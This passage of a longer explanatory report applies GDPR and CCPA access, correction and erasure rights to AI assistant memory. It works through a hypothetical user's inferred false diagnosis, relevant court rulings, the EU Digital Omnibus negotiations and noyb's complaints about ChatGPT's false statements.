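| asterisks, never restored | 38.7% | 26.8% | 21.6% |

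The labels therefore lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while crude masking lowered it severely. The result depends heavily on the detector. With GPT-5.2 as the detector, Mem0's accuracy fell to 32.2%.

The privacy benefit is less certain than the accuracy figures. Chen and colleagues measured leakage risk by detection scores, so the main results don't show how much an attacker could recover. The best detector still missed or mislabelled some private details. The researchers also timed the detectors on a data-centre graphics card, which doesn't show how fast they would run on a phone.

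The method also suits some facts better than others. A model can draft a letter to "EMAIL_1", but it can't list the side effects of "MEDICATION_1", so Ana has to send the word "lithium" to the cloud to get an answer about it. And because the label shows the type of fact it replaces, "takes MEDICATION_1" is still health data if the company can link it to Ana's account.

### Which of Ana's records survive

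Suppose Ana uses the assistant for lesson plans and scheduling. The company has told her about its memory feature and relies on legitimate interests to remember ordinary facts, but it has never asked for her explicit consent to remember health information.

| Record | GDPR | CCPA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: lives in a town of 140,000 | neither task needs it | more than the minimum | drop |
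| R2: teaches chemistry at a secondary school | needed for lesson plans | expected | keep |
| R3: her brother Rui is staying with her | useful during the visit; also Rui's data | expected for a short time | keep until he leaves |
| R4: has an appointment every second Tuesday at 17:00 | needed for scheduling | expected | keep in the scheduling memory, with an end date |
| R5: asked about side effects of lithium | health data without explicit consent | arguable if the notice covers health and Ana hasn't limited its use | drop in the EU; better dropped in California |
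| R6: "has bipolar disorder" | health data without explicit consent, and wrong | not an expected use of her question | drop |

The only difficulty with R6 is that the software can produce it so easily. Explicit consent wouldn't be enough to justify keeping it, because Article 5 also requires data to be accurate, and one question is poor evidence of an illness. The company needs a rule that stops the model from inferring diagnoses from questions about medicines.

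R5 is harder because it is true and could be useful. If Ana comes back with another question about Rui's treatment, she may be glad not to explain everything again. If the medicine were hers, the company could keep the record with her explicit consent. But she can't consent for Rui, and none of the other exceptions in Article 9 clearly fits an assistant that remembers a relative's medicine. The company could offer to save the note only on Ana's device, where it would fall under her household exemption and the company would hold no copy. That protection would end if the device sent the note back to the cloud with her next question.

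Without R1, R5 and R6, the store would hold eight items (three records, a summary and four vectors) instead of 14. The lithium question would still be in the transcript of session 4, so the company also needs a retention period for chats. Ana's assistant applied none of these tests, so all six records are still in its store when she asks to see them.

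## Answering a request for access

On 10 December 2026, Ana writes to the company behind her assistant: "Please send me everything you know about me." The company has to check that the request really comes from her, search every place listed in its inventory, assemble what it finds, remove what it must withhold, explain the rest and send it all securely.

Ana doesn't have to mention the GDPR or give a reason, so support staff need to recognise a request made in ordinary words. She might even type her request into the assistant. Under the CCPA regulations, a business that receives a request through the wrong channel must either accept it or tell the consumer how to submit it properly.

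The company should save a snapshot of Ana's data as soon as the request arrives, because a background process could rewrite her memory before anyone looks at it. In its 2023 guidelines on access, the European Data Protection Board says a reply should reflect the data held when the request arrived as closely as possible, including data that is wrong or that the company had no right to hold. The company therefore can't delete R6 and send Ana a list without it.

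### The deadlines

Each law sets the same time limits for access, correction and deletion.

| | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm receipt | no separate deadline | 10 business days |
| Answer an access request | without undue delay, one month at most | 45 calendar days |
| Answer a correction request | without undue delay, one month at most | 45 calendar days |
| Answer a deletion request | without undue delay, one month at most | 45 calendar days |
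| Extend the deadline | by up to two months, if the complexity or number of requests makes it necessary | by up to 45 days, if necessary |
| Announce an extension and explain it | within the first month | within the first 45 days |
| Refuse and explain why | within one month | within 45 days |

The one-month period for answering Ana's request ends on Sunday 10 January 2027, so an EU company has until Monday to respond. A Californian business would have to confirm receipt by 24 December and answer by 24 January. With the longest extension, the deadline under either law would be 10 March.

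Under the Board's guidelines, a request isn't complex merely because answering it takes a lot of effort, so a company can't extend the deadline for everyone just because its memory store is badly organised.

### Checking who is asking

A reply to an access request about AI memory can contain details of someone's health, job and weekly routine, which makes it worth stealing. *GDPArrrrr* (Pavur and Knerr, 2019) describes an experiment in which Pavur sent access requests to 150 organisations in his fiancée's name, with her permission. About a quarter of the 83 that held data on her sent it without checking who was asking.

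Under Article 12(6) of the GDPR, a controller can ask for more proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts. Ana has an account, so logging in will normally be enough. If the company collected a copy of her passport, it would have another sensitive document to protect.

The CCPA regulations also let a business rely on its normal login, but the consumer must log in again before the business discloses anything. This protects Ana if she leaves her laptop open while Rui is staying with her. A consumer without an account who requests specific pieces of information must generally provide at least three details that match the business's records and sign a declaration under penalty of perjury. Facts from the AI's memory are a poor test of identity because other people may know them, as Ana's colleagues know what she teaches.

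California's 45 days run from receipt of the request, however long the identity check takes. The European Data Protection Board accepts that the GDPR deadline can pause while a company waits for proof of identity it genuinely needs, provided the company asked for it without delay.

### Finding the data and making a copy

The company should search every place listed in its inventory for Ana's user number, because most of her records don't contain her name. It must also ask its suppliers what data about her they hold on its behalf.

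Article 15(3) of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of their personal data. The applicant in *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023) had asked CRIF, an Austrian credit information agency, for copies of emails and database extracts about him, but CRIF sent a summary instead. The CJEU held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data, and that a controller must supply extracts, or even whole documents, if the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively.

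The court added that context is essential when a controller has generated data from other data. If Ana saw only the words "has bipolar disorder" in R6, for example, she would know that the company is wrong about her, but not why. She could see why if the company put her question about lithium beside the record.

Vectors are harder to copy usefully, because a faithful copy would be a file of several thousand numbers that is not intelligible to Ana. The company should tell her which vectors it holds, which texts it made them from and what it uses them for. It can attach the numbers if she wants them.

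The right of access can also cover logs. In *Pankki S* (2023), a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank wanted to know who had looked at his data. The CJEU held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of the consultations, but not to the names of employees who had acted on the bank's instructions, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. People carried out those consultations, but the reasoning also fits a log line showing that the assistant retrieved R6 during session 5.

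### What to withhold

Under Article 15(4), giving someone a copy of their personal data must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others. The GDPR's preamble says these can include trade secrets, but that protecting them shouldn't lead to a refusal to provide all information. The company should therefore black out only the names or lines that would affect others' rights and send the rest.

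The company has little to remove from its reply to Ana. The records about Rui came from her own messages, so she learns nothing new from getting them back. The company can remove the names of engineers from the logs. If the assistant had read a connected mailbox, the company would have to check whether the copy revealed something about another person that Ana didn't already know.

California has a list of details that a business must never disclose in response to a request to know:

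- Social Security, driver's licence and other government ID numbers;
- financial account numbers;
- health insurance and medical identification numbers;
- account passwords, and security questions and answers;
- unique biometric data, such as a fingerprint scan.

The business must still say that it holds this type of information. If Ana had pasted her driver's licence number into a chat, a Californian business would have to mask the number in the transcript and tell her that it holds one. The list does not include diagnoses, so the business would have to disclose R6.

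### What to explain

Both the GDPR and the CCPA require the company to describe what it does with the data as well as provide a copy. The GDPR requires a fuller description.

| Part of the reply | GDPR, Article 15 | CCPA, sections 1798.110 and 1798.130 |
|---|---|---|
| The information itself | a copy | the specific pieces, if the consumer asks for them |
| Kinds of information | categories | categories |
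| Purposes | why the company uses it | why the business collects, sells or shares it |
| Who received it | recipients, normally by name | categories of third parties |
| Where it came from | any available information, if the source wasn't the person | categories of sources |
| How long the company will keep it | the period, or how the company decides | in the notice at collection |
| Transfers outside the EU | the safeguards | no equivalent |
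| The person's rights | correction, erasure, restriction, objection and complaint | in the privacy policy |
| Automated decisions | in the same reply | on a separate request |

#### Naming the recipients

Article 15 lets people ask about the "recipients or categories of recipient" of their data, wording that leaves unclear who chooses between the two. In *RW v Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that the person making the request chooses. A man had asked Austria's postal service who had received his data, and it answered with categories such as mail-order advertisers, charities and political parties. The court held that a controller must give the recipients' actual identities unless it can't identify them or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

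Recipients include processors, so Ana can learn which model provider received her prompts and which company stores her vectors. "Trusted technology partners" would not be an adequate answer. The CCPA requires only categories of recipients, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations require a business to describe them precisely enough for consumers to understand what type of company received the data.

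#### Explaining automated decisions

The GDPR requires more explanation when a company makes a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her as a poor credit risk. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce her rating.

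Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would meet this standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If an insurer's agent rejected Ana because of R6, the insurer could usefully explain that the agent would have accepted her without the record of bipolar disorder. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

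Most personalised replies don't involve a decision of this kind. The company should still explain how it builds the profile, because Ana can't otherwise make sense of R6.

### Receiving data in a reusable form

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability, which is separate from the right of access. It lets them receive data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format and take it to another company. But it covers only data that the person "provided", and only if the company processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract.

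European regulators interpret "provided" to include data observed from someone's use of a service, such as a search history or a fitness tracker's heart-rate readings. They exclude data the company created by analysing those observations. Ana's lithium question could therefore be portable, but R6 could not, because she never provided a diagnosis.

In Ana's case, the company relies on legitimate interests for its ordinary memory records, so Article 20 doesn't cover even the record "teaches chemistry". It could cover her chat messages if the company processes them to perform its contract with her. The right of access covers both the records and the messages.

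The CCPA combines the rights of access and portability. A business must provide the specific pieces of personal information in a form that an average consumer can easily understand and, where technically feasible, in a machine-readable format that lets the consumer move them to another company. California's right to know covers inferences, according to the attorney general's opinion, so a Californian could receive R6 in this format too.

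### How far back a Californian request goes

Section 7024 of the CCPA regulations requires a business to provide the personal information it has collected since 1 January 2022 and still holds, unless the consumer asks about a particular period. That start date should rarely matter for AI memory, because most of it is newer.

A business can leave out information older than 12 months if providing it would be impossible or involve disproportionate effort. The California Privacy Protection Agency considers effort disproportionate when the time or resources needed to respond significantly outweigh the foreseeable impact on the consumer of not responding. A business that never set up adequate procedures for requests can't claim disproportionate effort, so poor lineage is a bad reason for leaving out Ana's older records. If the business does leave them out, it must give her enough facts to understand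 why.

Some logs may be exempt from the search. A business doesn't have to search information if all of these are true: it isn't in a searchable or reasonably accessible format, the business keeps it only for legal or compliance reasons, and the business neither sells it nor uses it commercially. The business must tell the consumer what kinds of records it didn't search. A log that engineers use to improve the assistant wouldn't qualify for this exemption just because they also use it to investigate attacks. Separately, the "specific pieces" of information a consumer can obtain don't include data generated to ensure security.

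#### The separate right about automated decisions

California is giving consumers a right to ask how a business used automated decision-making technology to make a significant decision about them. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions concern lending and other financial services, housing, education, jobs, pay or healthcare. Insurance isn't on the list, so a Californian couldn't use this right in the insurance example above.

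The technology must replace or substantially replace human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency counts a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it would not meet this test.

The business has to explain why it used the technology, how the technology processed the consumer's information and what role its output played in the decision. It can leave out trade secrets. If a lender's agent used remembered facts to reject Ana's loan application, she would have to request this explanation as well as her data. An assistant that uses its memory of her job to suggest a lesson plan makes no significant decision, so the new right wouldn't apply.

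### Three answers that fall short

#### A screenshot of the memory page

The page might show Ana all six records and so look complete, but it would omit the vectors, transcripts and logs, and probably the summary. It also wouldn't tell her who received the data or how long the company will keep it. If the page doesn't separate stated facts from inferred ones, she might think she had once typed something about bipolar disorder and forgotten it.

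Some pages, such as ChatGPT's summary and Claude's list of topics, don't even show everything the assistant can draw on.

#### A chat export

An export of Ana's five transcripts would include her lithium question and everything she wrote about Rui. It may also contain memory records, since Dash and colleagues found their ChatGPT entries in this kind of file. Those entries show what ChatGPT saved at the time, but not whether the system later merged, rewrote or deleted a record. A background process can also create memories that never appear in a chat. Ana could read her whole export without learning that the company still holds R6 or that a supplier has a copy.

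#### The assistant's own reply

Asking the assistant "What do you know about me?" is the easiest method and the least reliable. The model answers from whatever the software puts in its prompt. The memory systems that Yang and colleagues tested retrieved at most five records per task. With that limit, Ana's assistant couldn't have all six of her records in its prompt at once. It also normally has no access to the logs or the vector index, and it may fill gaps with plausible guesses.

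Privacy instructions can make the answer less complete. An assistant told not to mention health unless the user does might leave out R6, the record Ana most needs to see. The conversation also creates another transcript, and the system may extract new memories from it.

A company can still use the first two as parts of a proper reply. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies should offer secure online access where possible, and a download page could provide the records, transcripts and logs with the required explanations.

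### A reply to Ana

This is the core of an adequate reply under the GDPR. The two suppliers and the retention periods are invented.

> Dear Ana, on 10 December 2026 you asked what we know about you. We do process personal data about you. This letter describes what we held on that date, and the attached files contain the full text. Our assistant's memory contained six records: (1) "lives in a town of 140,000" (session 1); (2) "teaches chemistry at a secondary school" (session 1); (3) "her brother Rui is staying with her" (session 2); (4) "has an appointment every second Tuesday at 17:00" (session 3); (5) "asked about side effects of lithium" (session 4); and (6) "has bipolar disorder". You did not tell us record 6. Our software inferred it from your question about lithium, and nobody checked it. Our software also wrote a summary of these records, which repeats record 6 and is in file A. We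 hold seven vectors, lists of numbers made from the records and the summary, which the assistant uses to find relevant memories. File B contains your five conversations. File C contains our logs about you, including the assistant's retrieval of records 2 and 6 while it helped you plan a lesson in session 5. We have removed the names of two engineers from file C and withheld nothing else. We use your data to answer you and to personalise the answers. This includes profiling, because our software draws conclusions about you. We have not used your data to make automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Halden Cloud stores your data for us. Verrin AI provides the language model and received your messages and the memories we retrieved. Both process the data in the EU. We keep conversations for 12 months, logs for 90 days and memories until you delete them or close your account.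 You can ask us to correct, delete or restrict the use of your data, and you can object to our use of it. You can do this by replying to this message. You can also complain to your data protection authority.

Article 15 doesn't require the company to state its legal basis, but Ana would find this useful because the legal basis determines how she can stop the processing. If the company were candid, it would also admit in its letter that it had no explicit consent to keep records 5 and 6. The company should deal with that problem without waiting for her to complain.

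In a response under the CCPA, the business could describe the suppliers by category. It would also have to list the categories of personal information and sources, and say whether it had sold or shared any of the information.

Email is a poor way to send a file of personal data, because the file may remain in an inbox for years. A download page that requires the user to log in again is safer.

### When a company may refuse

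Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a controller refuse a manifestly unfounded or excessive request, or charge a reasonable fee for it. The controller must prove that the request meets this description. The CCPA has a similar exception, and it also requires a business to answer no more than two requests to know from the same consumer in any 12 months.

An EU company can't refuse an access request merely because the person wants evidence for a dispute. In *FT v DW* (2023), a German patient asked his dentist for a copy of his medical records because he suspected mistakes in his treatment. The CJEU held that he was entitled to a first copy free of charge, even though his reason had nothing to do with data protection.

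Even a first access request can be excessive, according to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its *Brillen Rottler* ruling. In that case, a man in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and sent an access request 13 days later. The optician refused, citing reports that he regularly subscribed to newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. The man demanded at least €1,000 in compensation. To treat a first request as excessive, the controller must show that the person wanted to create an artificial claim for compensation and wasn't trying to learn about the processing or check whether it was lawful.

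A public record of many requests followed by claims can count as evidence. A court should also consider whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon afterwards they made the request and how they behaved. The Court of Justice of the EU left it to the local court in Arnsberg to apply this test to the optician's case.

People can claim compensation if a company unlawfully refuses their request, but they have to prove actual damage. Damage can include losing control of their data or not knowing whether a company has used it. They can't get compensation if their own conduct was the main cause of the damage.

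An AI company should rarely be able to rely on this ruling. Ana, for example, used the assistant for five sessions and wants to know what it has stored about her. Even if a user entered an invented fact to test whether the company would disclose it, the test alone wouldn't show an abusive intention, because the user would be checking how the company processes their data.

### The Digital Omnibus

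The European Commission wants to give companies more room to refuse access requests. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, which has since advanced as two bills. One amends the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that this amendment has been in force since July 2026 and postpones some of the Act's deadlines. The other bill would amend the GDPR and is still under negotiation, so it doesn't affect Ana's request.

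#### The proposal on abusive requests

The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse access, or charge for it, when people abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the controller would still have to prove abuse, but only to a "reasonable level", and the practical effect is speculative.

The European Trade Union Institute expects the proposed changes to have a serious effect on workers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers applied the changes to four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had asked for their data and information about how the platform matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated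 systems. The researchers argue that, under the proposed changes, Uber could have resisted by saying that the drivers wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

The study predicts how courts would apply a text that may still change, and it comes from a trade union body. The drivers could also have replied that learning how a company uses their data is a data protection purpose, but they might have needed a lawyer to win that argument before they saw any data. Someone who suspects that a diagnosis stored in an AI's memory cost them a job would face the same problem.

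#### The proposal on the definition of personal data

The Commission also wanted to state that information isn't necessarily personal data for one company just because another could identify the person. The EU's data protection bodies objected. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the body that supervises EU institutions, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

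The change would have mattered mainly for outside companies that receive records like Ana's under a random number.

#### What the Council and Parliament have done

The Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, dropped the new definition early. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi welcomed a first compromise that removed several of the changes it considered most dangerous (*The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). EDRi still wanted lawmakers to reject the whole package.

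A later draft dated 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), says in its recital on access that a request is excessive if the controller can demonstrate an abusive intention. This is close to the test in *Brillen Rottler*. The draft adds that repeated requests aren't automatically excessive, but it also mentions requests meant "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company could try to use that phrase against someone collecting evidence. The Council didn't adopt the draft in June. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech industry association, says a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time.

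The member states agreed their position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), it keeps the current definition of personal data and is meant to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests. Cornelißen points out that the Council's press release doesn't specify how much easier it would be to refuse such requests. That depends on the wording of Article 12(5), so the June recital only indicates the direction of the talks.

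A proposed Article 25a keeps part of the Commission's idea about personal data. Pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an outside company that can't identify the people in it. If that company passed the data to someone who could, the GDPR would apply again. Cornelißen adds that processors would always be covered, so a vendor storing Ana's memories on the company's behalf would still have duties under the GDPR even if it saw only user numbers.

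*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Parliament has not yet agreed its own, and noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules. Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027. Negotiations can start only after that, so companies answering requests this winter have to follow the current Article 12(5) and *Brillen Rottler*.

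## Correcting a wrong fact or inference

Ana finds record 6 in the company's reply and writes back: "I don't have bipolar disorder. Please correct this." The company has to decide whether the record is wrong, what should replace it and how to stop the software from writing it again. The deadline for answering is the same as for her access request.

### Four kinds of error

The right repair depends on how the record went wrong.

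| Error | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| a fact that is no longer true | Ana moves to the capital, but R1 still places her in a town of 140,000 | replace it, or add the dates when it was true |
| a fact the system misheard or misread | Ana mentions an appointment every second Tuesday, and the system writes "every Tuesday" | replace it with what she said |
| a fact about somebody else | Ana pastes in a colleague's CV, and the system records that she speaks Polish | remove it from her profile |
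| an inference the evidence doesn't support | R6, "has bipolar disorder" | remove it, unless there is something true to put in its place |

Support staff can settle a dispute over a misheard fact by checking the transcript, but doing so can mislead them about the other errors. If Ana has moved, her old message will still appear to confirm R1, and the colleague's CV does mention Polish.

Moving the diagnosis in R6 to Rui would be another unsupported inference, even though he is the one who takes lithium. Doctors also prescribe lithium for some kinds of depression, and Ana never said why Rui takes it.

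### What the GDPR requires

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, even if nobody complains. The right to correction under Article 16 also lets people add their own statement to incomplete data.

Whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. In *Nowak*, the case about the trainee accountant's exam, the CJEU said that a candidate can't use the right to correction to fix wrong answers afterwards. An exam is meant to measure what the candidate knew that day, and the mistakes are part of that measurement. The data would be inaccurate if the institute had mixed up two candidates' scripts, or if a comment didn't match what the examiner actually thought.

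By the same reasoning, R5 is accurate because it records a question Ana did ask. A log line showing that the assistant retrieved R6 in session 5 is accurate too, and changing it would falsify the log. Lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Accuracy (Article 5(1)(d) GDPR)* makes the same point about meeting minutes, which record what someone said whether or not it was true. R6 itself has a different purpose. The assistant uses it as a description of Ana, so it has to be true of her.

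#### How much proof a company can ask for

The CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025) summarises *Deldits*, the leading case on proof. Hungary had granted refugee status to an Iranian transgender man based on medical certificates about his gender identity, but its asylum register listed him as female. When he asked for a correction, the authority refused because he hadn't proved he'd had surgery.

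The court held that an authority may ask for evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reasonable to require, but never for proof of surgery. Demanding such proof undermined the right to physical integrity and was unnecessary because a medical certificate could be enough.

An AI company could reasonably ask Ana for very little proof. Its only evidence for R6 is one question about a medicine, and to prove that she doesn't have an illness, she would have to hand over far more medical information than the company already holds. Her word should be enough, and she shouldn't have to reveal whose medicine it is.

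A company could ask for more evidence if accepting a false correction might harm someone. For example, if its software had inferred that a user was 15 and switched on protections for children, the company would have good reason not to rely on the user's word alone.

Under Swiss law, by contrast, a person who disputes data held by a public body only has to claim that it is wrong, and the body must then prove that it is accurate, according to teaching material from the University of Basel.

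#### Restricting a record while the company checks it

The assistant could keep using a disputed record while the company investigates. Article 18 of the GDPR therefore lets people require the company to restrict its use of the data for as long as it needs to check the data's accuracy. The company may still store the data, but it needs the person's consent for almost any other use. Exceptions include legal claims and the protection of someone else's rights.

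To restrict R6, the company would exclude the record and the summary that repeats it from retrieval, and stop background processes from merging or rewriting them. Labeling the record "disputed" but leaving it in the prompt wouldn't be enough, because the model would still be using it. If the company concludes that the record is accurate, it must tell Ana before it lifts the restriction.

Restriction can also help someone who doesn't want a false record erased yet. If an insurer had rejected Ana because of R6, she might need the record as evidence. Article 18 lets her ask the company to keep the data without using it if the company was processing it unlawfully, or if the company no longer needs the data but she needs it for a legal claim.

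#### Telling the recipients

When the company corrects data or restricts its processing, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Verrin AI, the invented model provider in Ana's case, received R6 in a prompt during session 5, so the company has to notify it.

### Whether a guess can be inaccurate

R6 is false because it states a diagnosis as fact. If the record had read "30% likely to have bipolar disorder" instead, it would be much less clear that it was inaccurate.

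PANELFIT, a research project that wrote guidelines on EU data protection, argues that accuracy must be objective, so that different people checking the same data reach the same answer. Nobody can check a 30% probability against one person. If the estimate is good, about seven in ten people with that record won't have the disorder, and Ana may be one of the seven. EU regulators used a similar example in their 2018 guidelines on profiling. If a doctor's computer puts a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease, the profile isn't necessarily inaccurate even if the patient never develops the disease.

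However, the CJEU held in *Nowak* that the right to correction can apply to an examiner's comments, which are opinions. The 2018 guidelines apply this right to the profile itself as well as to the data behind it. A guess that Ana has bipolar disorder is also either true or false, unlike a value judgement such as "hard to please".

A probability can also be wrong in ways that people can check. Suppose that of 100 users who ask about lithium's side effects, 40 take lithium and 30 of those have bipolar disorder. The other 60 are no more likely to have the disorder than anyone else. A system that knows only that Ana asked the question should put the chance that she has it at roughly 30%. If it recorded 90%, the estimate would be wrong even before Ana objected. Once she says she doesn't take lithium, she belongs with the other 60, and even 30% is far too high.

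None of these sources settles whether a wrong guess made by software counts as inaccurate. The most sensible reading is that a guess isn't inaccurate just because it is wrong, but becomes inaccurate if the company keeps it unchanged after learning that its basis was mistaken. Otherwise a company could avoid almost every correction by labeling its records as guesses.

Labelling a record as a guess is still useful because it shows Ana that she never said this, and it could make the assistant more cautious if the software treats guesses differently from facts. But the label doesn't change the record's legal status much. "May have bipolar disorder" is still health data about Ana, and the company needs an exception under Article 9 to keep it. Even if the company could show the guess was sound, she could ask it to add her own statement to the record.

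The AEPD adds that companies should measure the quality of their AI systems' output as well as the input data. A company could ask a sample of users to check the inferences in their profiles. If most of the inferred diagnoses were wrong, the company would have a reason to stop inferring diagnoses.

### What California requires

Section 1798.106 of the CCPA gives consumers the right to have a business correct inaccurate personal information that it "maintains" about them. The deletion right covers only information collected *from* the consumer, so the correction right is a more reliable way for a Californian to challenge R6.

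Section 7023 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations requires a business to consider the totality of the circumstances when deciding whether information is more likely than not accurate, including what kind of information it is, how the business obtained it and what documents support either side. If the business got the information from someone else and has no documents to support it, the consumer's word may be enough to show that it is wrong.

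The business's own software produced R6, so that last rule doesn't strictly apply to it. But the business would still struggle to show that one question makes a diagnosis more likely than not.

Under the CCPA, a business may require documents from the consumer only if it needs them to rebut its own evidence that the information is accurate, and it may have to ask for fewer documents if the information harms the consumer. It can use what the consumer sends only to make the correction and to keep the records that the regulations require.

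#### Deleting instead of correcting

A business may delete disputed information instead of correcting it if the deletion doesn't harm the consumer or the consumer agrees to it. Deleting R6 wouldn't harm Ana. The regulations give an example where deletion would cause harm by making it harder to get a job, housing or credit. If an assistant that helps with job applications had recorded Ana's teaching qualification incorrectly, deleting the record could leave the qualification out of her next application, so the business should correct the record.

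#### Keeping the correction in place

The business must also ensure that the information stays corrected, and have its service providers do the same. In the regulations' example, a business that regularly buys customer data from a data broker has to stop the broker's next update from restoring the mistake. The example doesn't mention AI memory, but a system that rereads old chats can restore a mistake in the same way. The agency will consider whether a business took steps to prevent this.

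A business can delay correcting backups until it restores or next uses them. After the correction, the consumer can ask to see the corrected information, and this request doesn't count towards the limit of two requests to know in 12 months.

#### Finding the source of the mistake

Since January 2026, a business that got the wrong information from someone else must either give the consumer the source's name or tell the source that the information is wrong and must be corrected. CalPrivacy lists this among the main changes for the year.

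The duty wouldn't apply to the company that inferred R6, since that company is the source. It could apply if Ana had moved her memories to a second assistant. The second company would then have to name the first or alert it to the mistake, although it might struggle to do either if she had pasted the memories in as plain text.

#### When the business refuses

A business that refuses to correct information about a consumer's health must offer to add a statement from the consumer of up to 250 words for each disputed item. If the consumer asks, the business must then make the statement available to anyone to whom it discloses, shares or sells the information.

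The business can refuse a repeat request about the same mistake for six months after denying the earlier one, unless the consumer provides new documents. It can also refuse a request it has good reason to consider fraudulent or abusive, if it documents that reason and explains it to the consumer.

### Repairing R6

Ana's request affects four of the 14 items in her store.

| Item | What is wrong | Repair |
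|---|---|---|
| R6 | it contains a false diagnosis | erase it |
| the vector for R6 | the system made it from the false diagnosis | erase it |
| the summary | it repeats the diagnosis, perhaps in other words | write a new one from R1 to R5 |
| the vector for the summary | the system made it from the old summary | compute a new one |

This leaves 12 items: five records, a new summary and six vectors. Editing one sentence of the old summary would be riskier than starting again, because the diagnosis may have influenced other sentences. For example, "Needs a calm routine" might be based only on the diagnosis. The company should also have the model write the new summary from only the five remaining records, since including the old summary could bring the mistake back.

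When making a correction, the company can easily forget to update the record's vector. If it changed the text but kept the old vector, a search for mood disorders would still find the record, even though the text no longer mentioned them.

Erasing R6 corrects it without the problems that the obvious replacements would create. "Does not have bipolar disorder" is also information about Ana's health, and she hasn't given her explicit consent for the company to keep any. "The lithium is her brother's" would record Rui's health instead, and he has rights of his own. Article 5 allows a company to erase or correct inaccurate data, and erasing R6 removes nothing useful to the assistant.

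### Stopping the mistake from coming back

The software could write R6 again the next day, because the transcript of session 4 still contains the question about lithium and R5 repeats it. A background process like ChatGPT's dreaming could read either one and make the same inference. If Ana makes the correction in a chat, the system may also extract "discussed bipolar disorder" from her message.

| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
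|---|---|---|
| overwrite the record | misheard facts | the system can extract the old version again |
| keep dated versions | facts that have changed, such as an address | the false version stays in the archive |
| add a "do not infer again" marker | inferences that the system is likely to repeat | the marker can reveal the sensitive fact |

Overwriting leaves the least data behind. If the transcript contains the correct fact, extracting it again will probably fix the error, but nothing in Ana's transcript corrects the false diagnosis.

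Dated versions suit R1. If the company records that Ana lived in a town of 140,000 until March 2027, the old fact remains true and could help explain an earlier conversation. But R6 was never true, so an archived copy would still be inaccurate health data, and a software fault could bring it back into use.

A marker would stop the system from repeating the inference, but anyone who reads "never infer that Ana has bipolar disorder" learns that the company once thought she did, and may suspect that it was right. The marker would be special category data for the same reason as R6. Replacing the name of the illness with a code computed from it would give little protection, because an attacker could compute the codes for a list of common illnesses and look for a match.

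CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026), guidance from France's data protection authority, addresses a similar problem in AI models. It recommends general rules that prevent a system from producing personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. For Ana's assistant, that rule would be never to infer a diagnosis from a question about a medicine. It would protect every user without storing anything about them.

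The company could add a marker to Ana's message in session 4 that tells the extraction software to skip it. The marker doesn't need to name an illness or give a reason. It wouldn't cover a new question about lithium in session 6, so the company would still need the general rule. The company should then run the extraction again on the old transcripts and check that R6 doesn't return.

A Californian business may also be able to keep R5 and change it to "asked about side effects of lithium, not for herself". That would remove the reason for the false inference without mentioning Rui, but it would still reveal that the question may have concerned someone Ana knows.

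### Why a memory is easier to correct than a model

The best-known complaints about false statements by ChatGPT concern text the model generated rather than stored memories. In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the date, saying it couldn't.

The case then moved slowly between regulators. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority attempted a settlement and decided in September 2024 that the case wasn't Austria's alone. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and the log lists no decision.

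A second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a much more damaging mistake. ChatGPT had told a Norwegian user that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third, mixing this false claim with real details of his life. noyb asked Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, OpenAI had already updated the model so that it no longer made the claim, but noyb argued that the model might still contain the false information. This case also went to the DPC, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026.

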